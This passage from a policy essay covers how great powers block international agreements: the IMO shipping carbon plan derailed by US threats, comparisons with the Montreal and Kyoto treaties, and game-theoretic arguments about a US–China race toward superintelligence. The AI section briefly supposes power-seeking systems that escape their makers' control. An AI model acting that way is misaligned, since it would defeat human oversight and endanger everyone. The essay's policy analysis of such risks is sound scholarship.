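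The United States walked out of the April 2025 talks and warned of "reciprocal measures" if the plan went ahead, but a majority approved it anyway. *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern as IMO Postpones Global Shipping Carbon Tax* (Schuler, 2025) reports a vote of 63 to 16, with oil producers making up the opposition. Another 24 states abstained. Up to this point, the case resembled Kyoto, where a majority went ahead without a great power.

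Formal adoption in October needed the support of two-thirds of the states voting. In August, four members of the American cabinet said countries supporting the plan "should be on notice" that the United States would retaliate. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) lists the penalties the United States set out just before the meeting, including visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and limits on access to American ports.

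Nine diplomats described more personal threats to Friedman and colleagues. American officials reportedly told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore in American ports, and told Caribbean diplomats that they might never enter the United States again. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly called several small countries himself. European envoys gave similar accounts in E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*. The American government denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said publicly that he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told AFP in an interview carried by TerraDaily that he had never seen a meeting like it in 28 years.

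On October 17 the members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to put off the decision for a year (CIMAC, *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework*). Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called the vote (Offshore Energy, 2025).

### Did the threats decide it?

The two votes come close to a natural experiment. The United States opposed the plan in both April and October, but only before the October vote had it spent months making specific threats. The plan's supporters won 63 to 16 in April and lost 49 to 57 in October. The two-thirds rule also made blocking easier. If the 106 states that took sides in October had voted on the plan itself, 36 noes would have defeated it, about 20 more than the 16 cast in April.

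But the April vote committed governments to less, since it only sent the text forward. Some that approved the draft may always have had doubts about a binding charge. A State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that American and Saudi opposition had helped countries with reservations to vote against the plan. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which register or own many ships, threatened to break with the rest of the European Union. Liberia, which has one of the world's two largest ship registries, also opposed the plan. Its position mattered because states with more than half of the world's tonnage could have overturned the decision by objecting in writing.

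Even so, the American threats were probably decisive in October. Second thoughts alone do not easily explain such a large swing in six months, and Wright took credit for it. The United States reversed the method of the Montreal Protocol by threatening small states' trade and travel if they joined. A country such as the Philippines, which supplies a large share of the world's sailors, could lose much more from American port rules than it could gain from slightly cleaner ships. A great power can therefore block a measure without a vote if other states depend on it for something they value more than the measure.

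The events of 2026 are less clear. Almost 100 delegations spoke on the subject in the spring, and *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the plan survived as the only agreed basis for the talks. But observers quoted in *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* (Eco-Business) thought only slightly more than half of the voting countries wanted it, well short of two-thirds. *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay* (Schuler, 2026) reports that 107 shipping organisations were asking for a different global framework by the time the next session opened on November 30. The United States proposed voluntary rewards for cleaner fuels, including liquefied natural gas.

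China, the European Union, Brazil and the small island states still backed the plan that week. The members put off adoption a second time all the same and approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes:

| | Plan approved in April 2025 | Text of December 2026 |
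|---|---|---|
| Targets | Two, running from 2028 to 2035 | One, splitting into two at an unstated date, with the numbers still open |
| A ship that misses its target | Pays for the excess | Pays, or invests in clean shipping projects and may earn a return |
| Help for developing countries | From a fund fed by the payments | Probably less, since weaker targets bring in less |
| First year ships must comply | 2028 | 2030 at the earliest |

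A group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how it would work, and that if shipowners chose their own projects, they would leave small islands until last. Talks resume in April 2027.

World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries" for blocking a design that most members supported, but the spring estimate suggests a larger problem. If barely half of the voting states wanted the plan when the talks were calmer, either the threats of 2025 were still working or the majority had been weak from the start, and the public record doesn't show which.

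Supporters can still act outside the IMO. Since 2024 the European Union has charged large ships for all emissions from voyages within Europe and half the emissions from voyages between Europe and elsewhere. Shipowners can avoid the charge only by giving up European ports, much as they could not avoid the rule on separate ballast tanks. But a regional charge covers only part of the world's shipping, and the United States could threaten Europe over that charge too. Tuvalu's foreign minister has talked of going to the International Court of Justice. The court could declare that states have a duty to act, but it could not collect a fee from ships.

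### Why some resistance gave way

| Resisting power | What it stood to lose | What others could offer or threaten |
|---|---|---|
| European Community on CFCs | Sales of a product that its own firms could replace | Loss of the American market |
| China and India on CFCs | Cheap refrigerators | $80 million, extra time and loss of trade with members |
| Russia on Kyoto | Very little | Forest credits and entry to the World Trade Organization |
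| United States on Kyoto, Paris and shipping | Oil, gas and coal sales, and freedom from rules it disliked | Very little that it wanted |

Beliefs mattered as well as material interests. Reagan's government accepted the science of ozone loss, while Trump has called global warming a "con job". That fits Sears's emphasis on leaders. But the United States also stayed out of Kyoto under Clinton, who accepted the science, so a change of president would not have been enough to bring the country in.

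Other states also had much better tools against a power that resisted the ozone treaty than they have against one that resists a climate treaty. Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs at the border, but making or moving almost anything emits carbon dioxide, so a similar trade ban would shut down most trade with the United States. The climate treaty's members would also suffer badly, which makes the threat hard to believe. A tax on a few products is more credible. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel, cement and aluminium, which gives foreign governments a reason to tax the emissions at home and keep the revenue. The charge may eventually influence exporters such as India, but it barely affects the United States, which sells Europe few of these goods.

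### Was ozone simply cheap to fix?

Sceptics argue that Montreal offers no lessons for harder problems because governments gave up so little. The figures largely support them. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone, so in Schelling's terms the smallest viable coalition was one country. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits of only $12 billion. Their method gives little weight to distant or catastrophic harm, but even much larger benefits to the United States would have been smaller than its costs.

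The low cost of replacing CFCs was partly a result of the treaty, though. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because nobody would have paid more for them. Once governments promised to restrict CFCs, several companies raced to supply replacements, and the cuts were easier than industry had predicted. Low cost also doesn't explain why China and India waited for the fund, since they expected to gain less than the United States did from preventing skin cancer and would have had to spend money on switching that they wanted for development.

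A fix can also be cheap for the world but ruinous for a particular industry. DuPont could sell the gases that replaced CFCs, but an oil company can't easily switch to selling solar power, even though solar has become cheap. The oil producers that opposed the shipping plan were defending their market, and cheaper clean fuel would make them more worried about losing it.

A later amendment to the Montreal Protocol supports this explanation. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs are hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed in Kigali to cut them by more than 80 percent over about 30 years. According to the 2022 assessment, this should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Kigali Amendment is in effect a climate treaty. Unlike Kyoto, it also requires cuts from developing countries, though on a later schedule, which partly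 met one of the Senate's old objections. In September 2022 the US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American chemical companies had already developed the next generation of gases and lobbied for the amendment, which will bar members from trading hydrofluorocarbons with countries that have not joined from 2033.

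## Could the United States or China block action on advanced AI?

The governments that held out against the ozone treaty joined once others could offer them money, time or access to markets. It is harder to think of an offer that would persuade the United States or China to slow down on advanced AI, because each hopes to gain wealth and military power from it. They also develop nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement that either one rejected would leave out many of those models.

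The danger is that people could lose control of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and it might help to build superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. If a superintelligent system pursued goals its makers had not intended, they might be unable to stop it, and humanity could go extinct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so governments have to judge the danger without direct evidence like the ozone hole.

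### Sears's AI case

Sears's last long case study starts in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. Sears counts AI among the failures, because the great powers treated it mainly as a route to national supremacy and never agreed that it threatened everyone. Sears writes in the dissertation's abstract, reprinted on the tribute page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, that the argument has important implications as the rivalry between the United States and China escalates.

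The theory's three variables fit this rivalry fairly well. China is catching up, which makes both governments worry about their relative position. Defence officials who want better weapons have more access to leaders than worried scientists do. A leader who has spent years thinking about a foreign rival may find superintelligence too speculative to worry about.

The verdict dates from October 2022, though, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The following May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2022 nobody had asked the great powers to accept or reject a treaty on superintelligence, whereas diplomats in 1946 were considering a detailed plan to control the atomic bomb. Sears planned a paper on "Superintelligence" and "Doomsday Machine" scenarios, according to Belfield's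 *Nathan Sears*.

Both ways of framing AI are still in use. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements from government agencies, technical bodies and the media. Some name adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks that ordinary regulation can handle. The paper also finds a tension between treating AI as a national security matter and treating it as a danger to humanity.

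### The argument over an American lead

The best-known case for treating advanced AI as a matter of national security came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, so the free world's survival depends on reaching it before China. In his view, a treaty would be too unstable because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first. He argues that a lead of a year or two would instead let the United States spend perhaps six extra months on safety at the critical moment.

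Gideon Futerman, a researcher at Oxford, used Sears's theory to attack this position. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Three of its seven uses of "existential" referred to a race with China, and only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to everyone. Futerman argued that this framing helps create the race it describes, because officials who believe national survival depends on winning will find it very hard to slow down, even with a lead, and their rivals will have little reason to trust an offer to cooperate. Futerman also thought an agreement might be easier than in 1946, since neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had.

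The main reply was that Futerman had treated a problem of incentives as a choice between stories. A government that understands how dangerous superintelligence is will also understand how powerful it is, so it will be tempted to break any pause and will expect its rival to do the same. Futerman accepted that this was the strongest argument against an agreement, but said it doesn't justify a race. Governments can still regulate AI in ordinary ways without signing a treaty or declaring an emergency.

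Aschenbrenner predicts that China would refuse restraint and concludes that the United States should refuse first. If his prediction is wrong, the United States will be the power that blocks an agreement, and nobody will find out that China would have accepted one.

### What the two governments have declined

Neither government has been consistently more willing than the other to sign international statements on AI:

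| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| AI safety, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Inclusive and sustainable AI, Paris, February 2025 | Declined | Signed |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
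| AI summit declaration, New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States has been more hostile to the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments on the subject. The next month, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposition, and the panel went ahead. China voted in favour and has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which it would like to host in Shanghai.

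None of these texts requires a country to stop training a model, so declining to sign one is very different from refusing restraint. Britain also declined the Paris statement, partly because it thought the text said too little about security. China declined the Seoul text on military AI in September 2024, but two months later President Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Signing also proves little about restraint, because the United States and China both signed at Bletchley Park and their companies have since trained much more powerful models.

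The United States and China have rarely held direct talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks and issued no joint statement. Trump and Xi reportedly discussed autonomous weapons in November 2026, but there is no public sign that the two governments have negotiated over limits on superintelligence.

American AI policy has stressed winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers". Chinese leaders talk more about humanity as a whole. Xi speaks of a "community of a shared future for humankind" and said in 2021 that no country can solve a global problem alone.

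Vuori argues that a state that calls something a threat to humanity is also claiming a leading position in the world, and that the claim can make a narrow interest look like everyone's. On Vuori's reading, such language helps China tell a consistent and moral story about itself while its position among the major powers is changing. Xi's phrases are therefore weak evidence that China would accept a burdensome limit. They may still have some effect, since Vuori notes that a state can suffer consequences for making such claims, and China would look worse if it openly rejected a limit after years of speaking for humankind.

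### A race as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to refute the case for racing using its own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and above all concerned with survival. They argue that a state in such a race would still have to get past three dangers.

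The first is war. A decisive advantage has to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it with hackers, conventional weapons or a limited nuclear strike. The racing state could avoid this if its rival didn't understand superintelligence, but then the state would have no one to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres and electricity involved would make that very difficult. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

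A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat every army. Finally, the few people who controlled that system would have the same advantage over their own country, so a race meant to protect American democracy from China could lead to its end.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would do best by holding back. Their illustrative payoffs are:

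| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

This is a trust dilemma. The United States does better by holding back if China holds back (a payoff of 10 rather than 2) and by racing if China races (1 rather than 0). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did.

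If China is certain to refuse, the United States races as well and restraint collapses, as the theory of the single blocking power predicts. But China also loses by refusing, getting 1 when it could have had 10. A government has good reason to refuse only if it believes the other side will. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a government should hold back if q is above one in nine. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

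The result depends heavily on the value of 2 for a state that races alone. Someone who believes that America could win and stay in control would set it above 10, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's slogan suggests a number closer to that than to 2. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America does not. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. But if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, it would do better to wait.

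### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad losing control of AI would have to be before a selfish state preferred to pause. In the model, two states each choose to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe lowers both states' payoffs by C. If a racing state wins, it loses control 15 percent of the time, while a pausing state that wins never does. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning.

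Let p be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let σ measure uncertainty about the technology. The speed gained by racing is B = 0.15/σ. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))p − 1

and to pause even though its rival is racing if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)p − 1

When two equal states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between that threshold and a second one at about 8.9, each wants to do whatever the other does, as in *The Manhattan Trap*. Above the second threshold, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the outcome.

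One refusal is therefore enough to end the pause if C is below 8.9 and not enough if it is higher. But even when the other state keeps its nerve and pauses alone, much of the danger may remain. The same formulas give very different results for a refuser that is ahead and one that is behind:

| The refuser | C above which the other state pauses anyway | Chance of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
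| An equal rival | 8.9 | 12% |
| A leader with a 90% chance of winning | 16.8 | 15% |
| A laggard with a 10% chance of winning | 1.0 | 5% |

The left-hand column gives the chances of winning when both states make the same choice. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If a clear leader refuses to pause, almost all of that danger remains, whatever the laggard does. If only a distant laggard refuses, about a third remains, and the leader can pause even if it does not think catastrophe is much worse than defeat. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and this laggard races, each regardless of what the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

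The "pause" in this model is closer to slow, cautious development than to a moratorium. A pausing state can still win, so someone always ends up with superintelligence, and it is always safe if the winner was careful. Pausing would be worth less if careful developers could also lose control. The model also ends once one state succeeds, although the loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

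Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite the Bletchley declaration, new safety institutes, an executive order by Biden, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll is useful evidence about voters, but the evidence about governments is weaker. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

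### If the least careful state decides

Rendall and colleagues argue, without a formal model, that a race would expose the United States to defeat, war and loss of control, and that the country may not need to race. At least in public, China doesn't obviously talk or act as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted that way either, since it has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chip under certain conditions. But if Americans keep insisting there is a race, China may feel compelled to join it.

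However, Roussel and colleagues note that critics of a moratorium cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The company's plan does not establish what the Chinese government's policy is, although the government could stop Alibaba if it wanted to.

Rendall and colleagues first give a pessimistic answer about the effect of a single refusal. When several actors judge for themselves whether a risky step is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The refuser might not even be a great power, since a 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed the dangers.

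Their second answer is more hopeful. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learned how to prevent this would have good reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In Hirshleifer's terms, restraint may follow the minimum rule, while safety research follows the maximum rule. A great power could refuse every limit on its AI and still adopt a safety method that someone else had funded.

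This would work best if the method were cheap and quick to apply. A government that thought it was in a race might skip a method that delayed its project by six months. Some safety research also makes AI more useful, so sharing it could speed up the country that refused to cooperate.

### Threatening the refuser's projects

A state that wants to pause could also try to stop its rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction. Each great power would warn the others that it would sabotage any project close to giving one of them dominance. It could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack power supplies or data centres.

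This proposal addresses the main reason one refusal might cause an agreement to collapse. If the other states could keep the refuser from using its lead, they would have much less to fear from holding back. The threat of being stopped might also persuade a government not to refuse.

The main objection is that the threat may not be credible, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Barrett's conditions apply here too, and an attack on data centres would certainly be severe, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then the government might have only weeks to act, and it would have to be sure of what it was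 seeing. Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but nobody knows whether they would stop a project or only delay it.

Threatening sabotage could also make an agreement harder to check, because a government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its projects or spread them among many sites. Katzke and Futerman think an explicit threat may be unnecessary, because fear of war could be enough to enforce an agreement once leaders understand how likely a race is to cause one.

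### What would make one refusal matter

The harm a refusal does depends first on how far behind the refusing country is. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are only months behind the best American ones.

A lead of a few months is too short for Aschenbrenner's plan, which would use up about six months on extra safety work. With such a lead, if American companies paused alone for a year, a Chinese company could pass them well before the year ended. The real gap could be larger, because leading companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Chinese companies might also slow down without new American models to learn from. Even so, China looks more like the equal rival in Roussel and colleagues' model than the distant laggard, and its refusal would leave most of the danger in place.

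Computing power is much less evenly divided. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers the group could identify, and China about 15 percent. In the example with five units, that is nearly four units for the United States and less than one for China. If danger simply rose with the amount of computing, the United States could block a limit by staying out, while China could do so only by expanding greatly. But if one badly controlled project is enough for a catastrophe, China's share is already large enough to block a limit too.

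If China refused to limit advanced AI, other states could use its access to chips to put some pressure on it. American companies design most of the best AI chips, a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the factories that make them need machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, though it has loosened some of the rules. To persuade China to accept a limit, it could offer to allow more sales or threaten to allow fewer.

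Nobody has similar power over the United States. Taiwan could hardly cut off the country it relies on for its defence. China can restrict exports of the rare earths American manufacturers need, as it did in 2025, but that would hurt many industries before it slowed an AI laboratory. An American refusal would therefore be harder to overcome than a Chinese one, as it has been with the climate.

All of this matters less if states can check what their rivals are doing. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. A country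 could protect its secrets by keeping those data centres separate from the ones its army uses.

That optimism is easier to justify for checking a data centre's size than for checking what it is used for. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, and the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. Inspectors would need to know which the chips were doing, perhaps from devices built into them, and both governments would worry about what else those devices revealed.

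Better algorithms could make the development of advanced AI much harder to control. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would be harder if developers needed less computing power or could spread the work over many sites, and Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build advanced AI. At that point, an agreement between the United States and China would remove the two biggest projects, but the two countries would also have to keep dozens of others from starting their own.
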